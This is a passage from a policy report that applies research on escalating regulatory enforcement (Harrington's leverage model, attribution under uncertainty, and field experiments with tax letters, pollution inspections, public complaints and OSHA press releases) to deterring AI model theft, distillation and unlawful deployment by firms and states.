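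A defiant firm can spoil the test by promising to reform and asking for more time. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showed that a rational firm will often put off complying if it expects to negotiate a cheaper deal later. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that regulators should respond to delay by moving the firm up the pyramid, with heavier penalties and more frequent inspections.

The theory also holds that a credible harsh measure makes the mild ones work. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them, which Braithwaite and his co-author called "benign big guns". The central bank, for example, could take over other banks. The study could not measure whether these agencies got better results, so it supports the theory only weakly. A drastic power is also not enough on its own. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a station off the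 air, it has no believable threat against a small breach, because everyone knows it would not go so far. Intermediate measures give it threats it could carry out.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. They had no state regulator, and typically punished a first offence lightly and repeated or serious offences more heavily. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone taking too much from the common land could demand cash and saké on the spot, while the gravest offenders faced banishment. A light penalty reminded the offender that someone was watching and reassured neighbours that they were not foolish to obey. But these villagers depended on the same land and could not easily leave, whereas a developer that buys access to a foreign model through a reseller has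 no such tie to the community whose rules it breaks.

### How a small fine can produce compliance

American firms seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time, although inspections were rare and fines were small. The economist Winston Harrington explained this with a mathematical model of escalation in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988). In the model, a regulator sorts firms into two groups by their record and watches one group more closely.

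Suppose compliance costs a firm 10 per period and the law caps the fine at 15. Firms treat a cost due next period as 0.95 of the same cost today. The regulator inspects firms in the ordinary group with probability 0.1. When it catches a violator there, it imposes no fine but moves the firm to the watched group, where it inspects with probability 0.5 and fines violators 15. A watched firm that passes an inspection goes back to the ordinary group.

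A watched firm that looked only at the current period would violate, because the expected fine is 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 and compliance costs 10. But the firm also cares about getting out. Let W be the total discounted cost, starting in the watched group, of complying while watched and violating after release. Let O be the cost of the same plan for a firm that starts in the ordinary group. Then

O = 0.95 × (0.9 × O + 0.1 × W)

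W = 10 + 0.95 × (0.5 × O + 0.5 × W)

The solution is about 30.6 for O and 46.8 for W. The table compares this plan with the alternatives.

| Plan of a firm now in the watched group | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|
| Comply while watched, violate after release | 46.8 |
| Never comply | 150 |
| Always comply | 200 |

Complying costs the watched firm 2.5 more this period than the expected fine, but it gives the firm a one-in-two chance of release, which is worth about 7.7. Economists call this effect leverage. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) restates the general formulas, which imply that a watched firm in this example would comply at any cost up to about 32.

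An ordinary firm still violates, because complying would cost it 10 and spare it only a small risk of being watched. In the long run, the watched group settles at one firm in six, where as many firms enter it as leave it. Only these firms comply, so compliance is about 17%. The regulator carries out about 17 inspections per 100 firms each period. If it spread them evenly, every firm would face an expected fine of 2.5, less than the cost of complying, and none would comply.

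However, spreading inspections evenly is a weak baseline. The regulator could pick just under a quarter of the firms at random and inspect each with a probability just over two-thirds. With the same number of inspections, it would get nearly 25% compliance, though the chosen firms would have done nothing to deserve the attention. The regulator can do as well with the two groups if it releases firms from the watched group more slowly. If it inspects watched firms with probability 0.3, they still comply but stay in the group longer, so a quarter of all firms comply with only 15 inspections per 100 firms.

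Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that the model's results also depend heavily on firms being identical and the regulator knowing their costs, and may not hold otherwise. In the example, a firm with a compliance cost of 40 would never comply, so it would stay in the watched group permanently and use up inspections. *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* offers a different explanation for the high compliance, in which the agency overlooks some violations in return for better behaviour elsewhere. Still, studies of polluters have found patterns that fit the two-group account.

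Closer supervision can deter an AI firm before the regulator fines it, because it makes the firm's next violation more expensive. But the regulator must be able to inspect the firm and collect the fine, which may not be possible with a foreign developer.

### Formal models of AI enforcement

Researchers published several formal models of AI regulation in 2025 and 2026, but these contain little escalation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a one-period game in which a company complies when the yearly cost of doing so is less than ρ × (F + L), where F is the fine, L is the reputational loss, and ρ is the probability that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it. With an illustrative compliance cost of 100 million Indian rupees, a fine of 2.5 billion, a reputational loss of 1 billion and a ρ of 0.15, a company that defects expects to lose 525 million,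 so it complies. It would comply at any ρ above about 0.03. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than a higher maximum fine.

The same numbers can be applied to a foreign firm from which the regulator cannot collect a fine. The firm's expected loss is then only reputational, at 0.15 × 1 billion, or 150 million rupees. This still exceeds the cost of compliance, so public naming alone would be enough. But if the reputational loss were below about 670 million rupees, the firm would defect. The loss could easily be that small for a developer whose customers do not care how it trained its model, or whose government praises it for catching up.

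In other models, the regulator's behaviour can vary. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), users decide whether to trust AI, developers whether to comply, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate either developers or regulators. Punishing unsafe developers lowers its regulators' payoff and catching them raises it, so enforcement depends on which effect is larger. Both models describe regulators better than one in which the regulator always carries out its threats. But the regulator in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* can only enforce or not, so the game can't be used to compare an audit with a suspension.

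*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) proposes applying pressure at market entry rather than starting low and escalating. A company pays a fee to enter the market, and the regulator sets the terms so that entry is profitable only for models that meet its requirements. If companies calculate correctly, no official has to exclude anyone. This approach suits developers that want to sell openly, but it doesn't deter someone who steals a model to run it privately, because that person never pays the entry fee.

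### Whether states need help or punishment

How to apply escalation to states depends on why they break their promises. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states do so less often out of deliberate defiance than because a treaty is ambiguous or they lack the money, staff or time to comply. In those cases, the remedy is to clarify the obligation, demand regular reports and provide help. Freezing a state's assets would not supply the trained inspectors it lacks. They also hold that a treaty needs only an acceptable overall level of compliance, which may be well short of perfect.

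In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states mostly comply with treaties, and do so with little attention to enforcement, but they dispute that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. States often sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so a good record of compliance is little evidence that states would keep harder promises without the threat of punishment. They call a treaty deep if it requires states to depart far from what they would otherwise do. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the larger the penalty needed to stop it.

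A shallow AI treaty might require governments to publish a list of data centres that are already public knowledge. Nearly all would comply, and nobody would learn much from their compliance. A deep treaty might ban training models above a certain size, and a government that secretly kept training them could overtake all the others. Proposed AI agreements with their own escalation steps mostly aim at deep limits, for which the objection is strong. The objection shows that past success without punishment is poor evidence for doing without it, but it does not prove that punishment would work.

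Each of the two explanations can be true of some states, and a mild first response can help show which one applies. If a dependent state says that it cannot inspect its data centres, the other parties can offer to pay for inspectors. A government that accepts was probably telling the truth, but incapacity is a less plausible excuse for one that refuses both free help and visits by foreign inspectors. A major power seldom lacks staff, so its breach of a clear promise is more likely to be deliberate.

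### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

All these arguments assume that the responder knows who committed the violation. Doubt about this weakens deterrence because an attacker weighs the penalty by the chance of being identified. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, show that doubt weakens deterrence by more than this. In their model, several potential attackers face one defender, who sees imperfect evidence and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. The defender can miss an attack, perceive one that never happened, or blame the wrong attacker.

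One aggressive firm weakens deterrence against all the others. Suppose a developer's weights are stolen, the evidence fits firms A and B equally well, and the developer's government acts against a suspect only if it is at least 40% sure. If both firms are known to steal equally often, each is 50% likely to be the thief, so each risks a response. If A is instead known to steal three times as often as B, the same evidence makes A 75% likely to be the thief and B only 25%. B no longer risks a response, so it has reason to steal more, which in turn takes some suspicion off A.

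Attackers exploit this. American officials said that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, since North Korea was already a leading suspect. Defenders also make honest mistakes. In 1998, the Pentagon attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it found that the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In distillation, a campaign against the six Chinese developers that US agencies named in September could make it easier for a distiller elsewhere that buys from the same resellers to escape blame.

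Better evidence usually strengthens deterrence, but it can weaken it by making a government respond less often. Reducing false alarms helps, and so does detecting more attacks, as long as this doesn't make the attackers harder to identify. But suppose that a government used to act on evidence that was right 70% of the time, and a new forensic method splits those cases into some that are nearly certain and others that are doubtful. The government may now act only on the near-certain cases, so thieves face a response less often than before. It can avoid this by committing in advance to respond to some of the doubtful cases. Baliga and colleagues do not recommend a tougher policy in every case, however, and the best policy may be to retaliate less when attribution is especially ambiguous.

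They also advise a defender to focus on the attackers it can most easily deter, who may not be the most aggressive. These are attackers whose work is easy to recognise, or who would suffer most from a slightly stronger response. Among Chinese developers, that suggests focusing on a firm like Moonshot, which relies on overseas computing, before one that has moved to Huawei's chips. This is sound as deterrence, but a government that followed it would treat similar conduct differently because one firm was more vulnerable.

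In their model, access to a new weapon more destructive than all the others always benefits the defender, but access to a milder one can undermine deterrence. This is a challenge for anyone who favours intermediate measures. A government that would have frozen a thief's assets may settle for refusing visas once that option exists. But it may also refuse visas when the evidence is too weak for a freeze and it would previously have done nothing. Which effect is larger depends on how often the evidence is weak. Evidence about stolen weights is probably often weak, so the milder option could add more deterrence than it removes.

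### Violations that nobody can reverse

Gradual escalation lets a violator commit at least one violation with only a light penalty. That is tolerable when a factory exceeds an emissions limit for a month. But if an intruder copies a model's weights, the first violation may do all the damage, and no later step removes the copies.

The drawback of escalation in Harrington's example is that five firms in six are violating at any moment. More generally, *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen 2001) proves that sorting firms into two groups "provides no advantage" if the regulator's goal is full compliance. A firm that never violates never enters the watched group, so the threat of being watched adds no deterrence, and the expected fine in the ordinary group has to exceed the cost of compliance on its own. To achieve full compliance in Harrington's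 example, the regulator would have to inspect every firm with a probability of at least two-thirds, which takes four times as many inspections. Escalation therefore saves no inspections for violations that must not happen even once.

Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails against a profit-maximising firm that the regulator will meet only once. For an offence "so lucrative as to be beyond deterrence", they turn to incapacitation, meaning taking away the ability to offend, for example by withdrawing a company's licence. A foreign thief holds no licence from the victim's government, but that government may be able to withdraw the thief's access to chips, cloud computing and customers.

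The objection is weaker against other violations. A developer that distills a model sends queries for weeks or months, and each blocked account slows it down. Unlawful deployment continues for as long as the system runs, so a suspension prevents most future harm. Even with stolen weights, only the copying is irreversible. To profit from the model, the thief still has to run it, which takes computing power. Escalating pressure can therefore limit the thief's gains if the thief has not passed on or published the copy.

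### A top step that the target does not believe

Escalation also fails when the target expects the responder to stop halfway. In Harrington's example, watched firms comply because violation might cost them 15. The threat weakens in proportion as they come to doubt that the regulator will collect its fines, and they stop complying once they think the chance of collection is below about 31%. A fine of 5 would still persuade them if the regulator always collected it, so the top step's credibility matters more than its severity.

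Regulators can bluff for a while. Keith Hawkins found that British water-pollution inspectors presented prosecution as inevitable and humiliating, although the fines that followed were trivial. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that such a bluff would last in a country as litigious as the United States, where one firm could expose it in court. An agency can also reveal its own weakness, as Australia's broadcasting regulator did in 1987 when its chairman called it "a toothless tiger". One famous case in which an agency brings down a powerful company can make its threats credible for years.

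*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds that a state can sometimes deter attacks by other states by signalling that it can retaliate, even though the attacker cannot verify the signal. A major power is harder to deter this way because it can retaliate in turn. Beijing may take a chip restriction that Washington has already used more seriously than an asset freeze that a law merely permits.

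Making the top step harsher can also do harm. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* argues that violence at the peak of a pyramid is counterproductive, and that this refutes the "benign big gun" as a general theory. Its evidence is that nonviolent resistance to regimes has succeeded twice as often as armed struggle. Protest movements differ greatly from export-control offices, so the finding is a poor guide to chip licences, but it gives some reason to doubt that threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres would make its government cooperate more with audits.

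### Starting higher, or acting before proof

One way to handle irreversible violations is to start higher on the enforcement pyramid. *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators who enforced new energy-efficiency requirements strictly at first, then became more flexible once they knew which firms were willing to comply and how. The same order would suit a grave AI violation such as weight theft. A government could restrict the suspected firm's chip supply at once, then relax the restriction as the firm opened its servers to inspectors.

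If the responder starts by taking everything it can from a thief, the thief has no reason to stop using the model or to keep it from others. The responder therefore needs to hold some sanctions back or offer relief that the thief values. In Harrington's model, a closely watched firm spends more on compliance than the fine it expects, because complying may release it from that scrutiny. But a thief cannot prove that it has deleted every copy, so the responder would do better to tie relief to continued inspection.

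The other answer is to restrict access before proof is complete. A developer can slow down suspicious accounts while it investigates, and the US Commerce Department can require a licence for chips based on risk, without proving an offence. This gains time when the evidence takes months to gather and the thief needs only days. It is also consistent with the finding that waiting for certainty can weaken deterrence. A temporary restriction does less damage than a freeze if the suspicion proves wrong.

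Many suspicions will prove wrong if officials check many firms often. Suppose that each monthly review wrongly flags one innocent firm in fifty and that flagged firms stay restricted permanently. After three years, just over half of the innocent firms would be under restriction. Cason and Gangadharan note the same flaw in an older model, where firms classed as habitual offenders can never leave that group, so even occasional errors eventually put every firm in it. A restriction imposed on suspicion therefore needs an expiry date or a quick appeal.

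## Controlled experiments on mild enforcement

A firm that behaves better after a warning might have improved anyway. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning firms to different responses, since the groups should then differ only in the response they receive. Nobody appears to have done this with AI companies. The closest trials involved students playing for small sums, American employers behind on their taxes, and polluting plants in India and China. These trials test parts of the theory of escalation, mainly whether anything milder than a fine changes behaviour.

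### Talk and disapproval in the laboratory

Elinor Ostrom's villagers both talked to their neighbours and penalised them, so it is unclear from their history which mattered more. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested the effects of talking and fines separately in a laboratory. Players profited by drawing on a shared resource, but heavy use lowered everyone's return, and no outside authority enforced any limit. Some groups could talk, some could pay to fine one another, and some could do both. Talking alone raised earnings considerably. Fines without talking did little to raise earnings, because the cost of imposing and paying them used up much of the gain. Groups did best when they agreed on both a plan and their own system of fines.

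All the players lost when the resource was overused, which gave them a reason to keep their promises. Parties to an AI agreement might share a similar interest, but a developer and the thief who copied its model do not.

In a later experiment, players could express disapproval only as a number. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, put American and French students in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common account. Each token in the account gave 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group gained 0.6. Each player finished the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 20 if nobody contributed.

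For ten rounds, players could not respond to one another. In the next ten, some groups could assign penalty points, each of which cut the recipient's earnings for the round by 10% and cost the sender money. In other groups, the points only expressed disapproval, were free to send and did not reduce the recipient's earnings. Players saw contributions in random order and without names, so no one could carry a bad reputation into the next round. Disapproval was therefore a warning in this report's sense and the penalty was a sanction, and the experiment tested no response between the two.

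Average contributions rose from 6.6 to 9.0 tokens with disapproval and from 6.0 to 11.1 with penalties. Disapproval and penalties worked about equally well for the first five rounds. By the tenth round, groups with penalties were contributing clearly more, probably because players in the other groups had learned that nothing followed disapproval. In the last ten rounds, when players could use neither, contributions fell in all 23 groups.

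The penalties also lowered average earnings at first, because both the sender and the recipient paid. Earnings later recovered, but only to about the level of the groups with disapproval, despite the additional cooperation.

Disapproval seemed to work only when more than one player expressed it. Each player could receive up to 30 disapproval points, ten from each of the other three. Players who received more than 15 tended to contribute more in the next round, while those who received fewer tended to contribute less. One critic therefore could not give enough points to improve behaviour, whereas a single penalty point was enough. The players chose whom to criticise, so the points were not randomly assigned, and Masclet and colleagues present their effect on individuals as a conjecture. If it is right, a complaint from several governments should influence a developer more than the same complaint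 from one.

Average contributions with disapproval were also higher in groups that stayed together (9.0 tokens) than in groups that the researchers reshuffled every round (5.0 tokens). A foreign developer that expects no further business with its critic is more like the players in the reshuffled groups.

Players who had already contributed more than their group's average tended to contribute less after a larger penalty, perhaps in retaliation. Misdirected disapproval had no such effect. A government that is unsure who stole a model may therefore risk less with a mistaken complaint than with a mistaken fine. But the players had little money at stake. In the American sessions, a player's 20 tokens were worth about 67 cents. A company that could save months of training by stealing a model has far more reason to ignore criticism.

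### Letters and visits to firms behind on tax

American employers withhold tax from wages and must pass it on to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). *Heard it through the Grapevine* (Boning, Guyton and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment run with the IRS on 12,172 firms that the agency's algorithm had flagged as likely to be falling behind on these payments, but not far enough behind to get a routine visit. In early 2015 the IRS left 3,894 firms alone, sent a letter to 4,069 and sent an officer to 4,209.

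The letter said that the firm's deposits had fallen and mentioned possible penalties. The officer discussed the deposits in person, explained how the IRS collects tax and gathered basic information. Neither imposed a penalty. The trial therefore compares a warning with a light form of supervision, so it is the most relevant of the experiments to choosing between a warning and an intermediate response.

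The table gives the difference from the firms the IRS left alone. Before the trial, the average firm paid about $10,700 a quarter.

| Quarters after first contact | Extra tax per firm, letter | Extra tax per firm, visit | Rise in share of firms paying anything, letter | Rise in share of firms paying anything, visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $94 | $3,686 | 3.0 points | 12.9 points |
| 2 | –$112 | $2,726 | 1.1 points | 10.4 points |
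| 3 | $163 | $2,169 | 1.6 points | 8.0 points |
| 4 | $177 | $1,652 | 1.4 points | 6.9 points |

The letter briefly led a few firms to pay something, but its only effect statistically distinguishable from zero was the 3.0-point rise in the first quarter. The visit had a large effect that shrank by more than half over the year but did not disappear.

Payments also recovered somewhat among the firms that received no letter. The algorithm had picked firms at a low point, and some would have recovered anyway. An official who compared payments before and after the letter would have credited it with a recovery it did not cause. The same mistake is easy to make with an AI company that fixes a fault soon after a regulator complains.

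The visits also led some firms that were not visited to pay more tax. Each firm in the trial shared its tax preparer with 23 others on average, and a year after a visit those other clients were each paying about $243 more per quarter. Over the year, a visit brought in $10,233 from the firm itself and an estimated $12,258 from the preparer's other clients, though the second figure is much less certain. The effect on other clients took several quarters to appear, which suggests that preparers passed on the news when they next spoke to them. Neighbouring firms did not pay measurably more tax overall. If AI firms learn about enforcement in the same way, word of an audit would spread more through shared lawyers or cloud providers than through the industry at large.

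The effect of a visit on the probability of paying anything did not differ measurably between the largest tenth of firms, which had at least 67 employees, and the smallest tenth, which had at most two. In the first quarter a visit raised $6,595 more from the largest firms than from the smallest, probably only because the large firms had more tax to pay.

A visit cost the IRS about $220 and a letter about $4. Boning and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on visits raised about $102 and each dollar spent on letters about $80, but the estimate for letters is so imprecise that the true return could be zero. An agency with little money could still reasonably send letters, since they cost so little to try.

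The trial did not test escalation. Firms that the algorithm flagged again at the same level of risk after one quarter received the same treatment again, so most firms that ignored a letter got a second one, which seems to have had little or no effect. About 5% of the firms sent a letter rose to a higher level of risk, at which the IRS routinely contacts firms in person, but so did 5% of the firms it had left alone. The researchers did not assign those contacts at random, so the results cannot show whether a letter makes a later visit more effective or only delays it by a quarter. The results also cover only one year, so some firms may have paid sooner without paying more in the long run.

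### Why extra inspections achieved little in Gujarat

Closer supervision had much less effect in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues persuaded the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. The plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more often than the others.

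The likely reason is that the extra inspectors visited the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it visited half the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten visits. If ten plants in a hundred are extreme polluters, ten random inspections will find one of them on average, but an official who knows roughly which plants they are will find several. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection in the trial's treatment group cost the plant, on average, about half as much as an ordinary inspection. Inspectors mostly reserved costly consequences for extreme polluters, and the random visits were less likely to reach them.

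Duflo and colleagues then used a model of the regulator's behaviour to compare the two ways of choosing plants. In the simulation, inspections of plants the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This result depends on the model as well as the trial. The researchers also found that the regulator knew little about how much most plants polluted, so its choices were far from ideal and better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

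Targeting may also explain part of the contrast with the American tax visits, which all went to firms that an algorithm had already flagged. This evidence suggests that an AI regulator with few inspectors would do better to follow complaints and past violations than to visit every developer. This approach resembles Harrington's model, which concentrates inspections on a watched group of firms with bad records. It would help less with model theft, where a regulator may have no record to guide its choice.

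### Public and private complaints in China

A regulator sometimes knows about a violation and does nothing. In China, monitors at 24,620 major polluting plants report emissions every hour to officials and the public, yet more than a third of the plants broke a limit in 2019. Local officials told researchers that politicians expected them to protect production and jobs, which usually meant lax treatment of economically important firms. They also feared that pollution could cause protests, which could end a career.

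Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, tested whether complaints could change that balance. The researchers assigned about a seventh of the plants to no complaint, five-sevenths to private complaints and a seventh to public ones. From May to December 2020, volunteers complained when a plant in one of the complaint groups broke a limit. A private complaint went to the regulator or the firm by phone, direct message or website. A public complaint was a post on the social network Weibo that tagged the local regulator. Both kinds used essentially the same wording and contained only information that officials could already see in their own data.

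On an average day, 0.94% of the plants without complaints broke a limit. Private complaints cut that rate by about 24% and public ones by about 62%. Public complaints also reduced the concentration of sulphur dioxide in emissions by 12.2% and of a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7%. The effects of private complaints on emissions were much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

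Publicity seems to have worked by making regulators act. The researchers promoted half of the public posts by buying each about ten likes and shares. An ordinary post received fewer than one. Regulators were 40% more likely to reply to the promoted posts and nearly 65% more likely to investigate on site. Companies' concern for their image was probably less important, because makers of consumer goods responded no more consistently than other firms. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints appeared to shift regulators' attention from economic growth towards preventing unrest.

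Firms in the trial could still be penalized. Chinese regulators had to begin with a warning and give the firm a month to improve, and could impose a large fine or a shutdown only if a second inspection found the problem unsolved. Officials often chose not to escalate. The trial is therefore evidence about the effect of publicity when a regulator has the power to punish the firm, and much weaker evidence about its effect without that power.

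The reductions came almost entirely from plants that had violated a limit in the seven weeks before the trial. This may be only because those plants had more violations to cut, and the researchers found no sign that frequent violators reacted more strongly to a first complaint. The drop was especially clear for extreme violations, at more than twice the limit. Most large plants already owned the equipment they needed but sometimes switched it off to save energy, so they could comply by switching it back on. An AI company that has disabled a safety filter to save money could respond as quickly, but one that has to retrain its model could not.

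The estimated reduction in violations was larger for state-owned firms than for private ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. State ownership evidently did not protect a polluter from public complaints. This is encouraging for cases where a local government shields a firm from national policy, since Beijing had set the pollution limits and encouraged citizens to complain. It is weak evidence about a developer whose national government approves of its conduct. Chinese residents breathe the pollution from a local factory, but they lose nothing when a Chinese company distills an American model, so a foreign government that names the company cannot count on the same domestic pressure.

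Complaints could also have drawn inspectors away from other polluters. To check this, the researchers assigned 95% of plants to the complaint groups in some cities and 70% in others. Plants without complaints did not violate more often in the cities with more complaints. Sulphur dioxide in the surrounding air was about 3.5% lower in those cities, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

### Governments and one-off violations

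None of these trials assigned different responses to states, or to firms outside the reach of the authority trying to influence them. Even the Chinese state-owned plants answered to officials who could shut them down. A trial on states would be very hard to arrange because there are few major powers, their disputes differ, and no government would decide at random whether to restrict a rival's chip supply.

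War games and survey experiments offer a partial substitute, because a researcher can vary the scenario at random. Participants might read that a foreign company has stolen a model's weights, with half told that the evidence is strong and half that it is doubtful. They would then choose between naming the company, restricting its access to chips and freezing its assets. No published war game or survey experiment appears to have done this for model theft, unlawful AI deployment or the theft of secrets by a state's hackers. Such a study would mainly show which response people prefer. To learn how the accused government would react, the researcher would need players who think as its officials do, and even those players would not face the real consequences of their choices.

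The violations in these experiments were also easier to detect than model theft. Players in the laboratory saw every contribution, the IRS had a record of every payment, and monitors at the Chinese plants reported emissions every hour, but a stolen model on a private server produces no such record. Even the public complaints in China left more than a third of the violations in place. That is a good result for daily emissions but not for the theft of weights, where one success can be enough to cause the harm.

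## Statistical studies of firms and individual infringers

Researchers can seldom assign heavy fines or national laws at random, so they study the effects using ordinary enforcement records. These records can mislead, because regulators inspect the firms they suspect and punish the ones that misbehave. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) gives an example from American paper mills. In a simple comparison, a mill was more likely to break pollution limits in the year after an inspection, because inspectors had been visiting the most likely violators. After correcting for this, Shimshack and Ward found that inspections reduced violations.

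They made the correction by comparing each mill with its own usual behaviour and by using changes in how often the state inspected other mills, which have little to do with any one mill's conduct. Other methods compare firms just above and just below a cut-off, compare countries with and without a new law, or model how firms decide. All these methods need an assumption in place of random assignment, so their results are less certain than those of a good trial.

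### A high-priority list for polluters

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts sort industrial plants by their record under the Clean Air Act. A plant with a violation becomes a regular violator. If the violation is serious or the plant keeps offending, regulators can classify it as a high-priority violator. The plant leaves that category only after resolving every outstanding violation. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies this system, which is probably the closest real counterpart to Harrington's two groups of firms, using data on 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013.

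| Per quarter | In compliance | Regular violator | High-priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Chance of a large investment to fix violations | Not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

A Texas refinery entered the high-priority category in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. When it later had a small release much like its earlier ones, regulators doubled the fine. It left the category in 2013, after two investments that included better emissions monitors.

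High-priority plants also pay higher fines, so their behaviour alone does not show whether they are trying to avoid the fines or the status. In Blundell and colleagues' model, a plant decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control now or risk further inspections, fines and time in high-priority status. Enforcement differs between regions and industries, so some plants face steeply rising fines and others do not. The researchers compared how readily plants invest under these different conditions to estimate how much each consequence matters to the plants.

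Three months in the high-priority category burdened the average plant as much as a $10,900 fine would have, in addition to the actual fines and inspections. This is more than the average fine in the category. Blundell and colleagues suggest that the status may harm a plant's reputation and its relations with the surrounding community. Reporters had obtained and published an EPA watch list of high-priority plants that were slow to fix their violations, and its publication appears to have drawn the attention of local politicians and environmental groups.

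The status alone would seldom make a plant invest. A large investment was as burdensome as a $480,000 fine, and the status, equivalent to a fine of $10,900 a quarter, would take 11 years to reach that amount. The burden of the status also varied widely among plants. For the largest group, 44% of plants, a quarter with the status was equivalent to a $5,600 fine. For another 17% it was equivalent to a $38,500 fine, and for about 5% it seemed to be no burden at all.

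Blundell and colleagues then simulated a regulator that fined all violators alike and whose high-priority label imposed no burden on a plant. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage rose by 164%. To keep damage at its original level, the regulator had to collect 519% more in fines. In an earlier version of the paper, with nearly identical main results, the share of plants in the high-priority category rose from 1.3% to 30%. Under equal fines, minor offenders pay more and persistent ones pay less, so a plant with expensive repairs can keep paying and polluting.

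The size of this benefit depends on how much firms differ. When the researchers assumed that all plants had the same costs, damage rose by only about 21%, and the true change could have been zero. Raymond had warned that Harrington's results might not hold if firms differed, but in this model the differences made escalation more valuable. Doubling the fines at the top step, for high-priority plants, cut damage by less than 3%.

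The simulation removed the rising fines and the cost of the status together, so it does not show what the status would achieve without fines. It also relies on plants predicting regulators' behaviour correctly, and the data record only large investments. How plants left the status may be the most useful detail for AI enforcement. Plants in the high-priority category that did not invest stayed in it the following quarter, while about half of those that invested were back in full compliance. A regulator could similarly supervise an AI developer more closely until it fixes the fault, an exit that the public list in H.R. 8283 does not offer.

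### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety rules, inspects fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. In 2009 it began using publicity more. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studies the press releases it issued about employers with heavy penalties. In one early case, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 for violations that included missing guardrails, and the local newspaper reported it the same day.

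From May 2009, OSHA's regional offices were to issue a press release when the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. An employer with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that OSHA is far more likely to publicise the first. OSHA told only its own staff about the rule, so employers had no reason to bargain for a penalty just under the cut-off. Johnson could therefore treat publicity near the cut-off as almost random.

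Johnson looked mainly at employers near the one named in a press release. After the release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%, so reading about a neighbour's penalty seems to have influenced employers more than being inspected themselves. The effect weakened with distance but, according to Johnson's 2022 slides, extended to 50 kilometres.

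Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. The number is large because a press release reaches many employers. For example, if it reached 280 workplaces and improved each by three-quarters as much as an inspection would, it would have the same effect as 210 inspections. The result is sensitive to such assumptions, and Johnson's 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of at least 40.

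OSHA records violations only where it inspects, so if a release changed which workplaces OSHA inspected, recorded violations could fall without any employer becoming safer. Johnson examines this weakness in an appendix. Inspections after a death or very serious accident are a useful check, because such accidents bring inspectors whether or not there has been a release. These inspections also became less common near publicised employers.

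In Johnson's 2017 draft, publicity led to substantial improvement among employers in strongly unionised areas, whether or not their own staff had a union, but employers elsewhere did not improve. Johnson measured union strength by the share of a county's workers who belonged to a union and by whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which weakens unions. The likely explanation is that workers who read about a dangerous plant nearby can use the story to demand changes if they have enough bargaining power. Publicity also had a larger effect in areas with robust local newspapers.

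The Chinese trial of public complaints, published in 2024, supports the finding that publicity works but suggests a different reason. Publicity seemed to make regulators act in China, while in the American study it seemed to help workers. In both countries it reached people who could put pressure on the firm. An AI developer could face the same pressure if its engineers or business customers object to unlawful deployment.

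### Paper mills that ignored formal orders

Shimshack and Ward found that mild measures had much less effect. They followed 217 large pulp and paper mills in 23 state jurisdictions from 1988 to 1996. The mills reported their own discharges every month, and the researchers found no sign that the mills reported differently when an inspector was present. Regulators imposed only 24 fines for the two pollutants in the study, averaging $48,000. They also took 44 intermediate actions, mostly formal orders, notices of noncompliance and consent orders.

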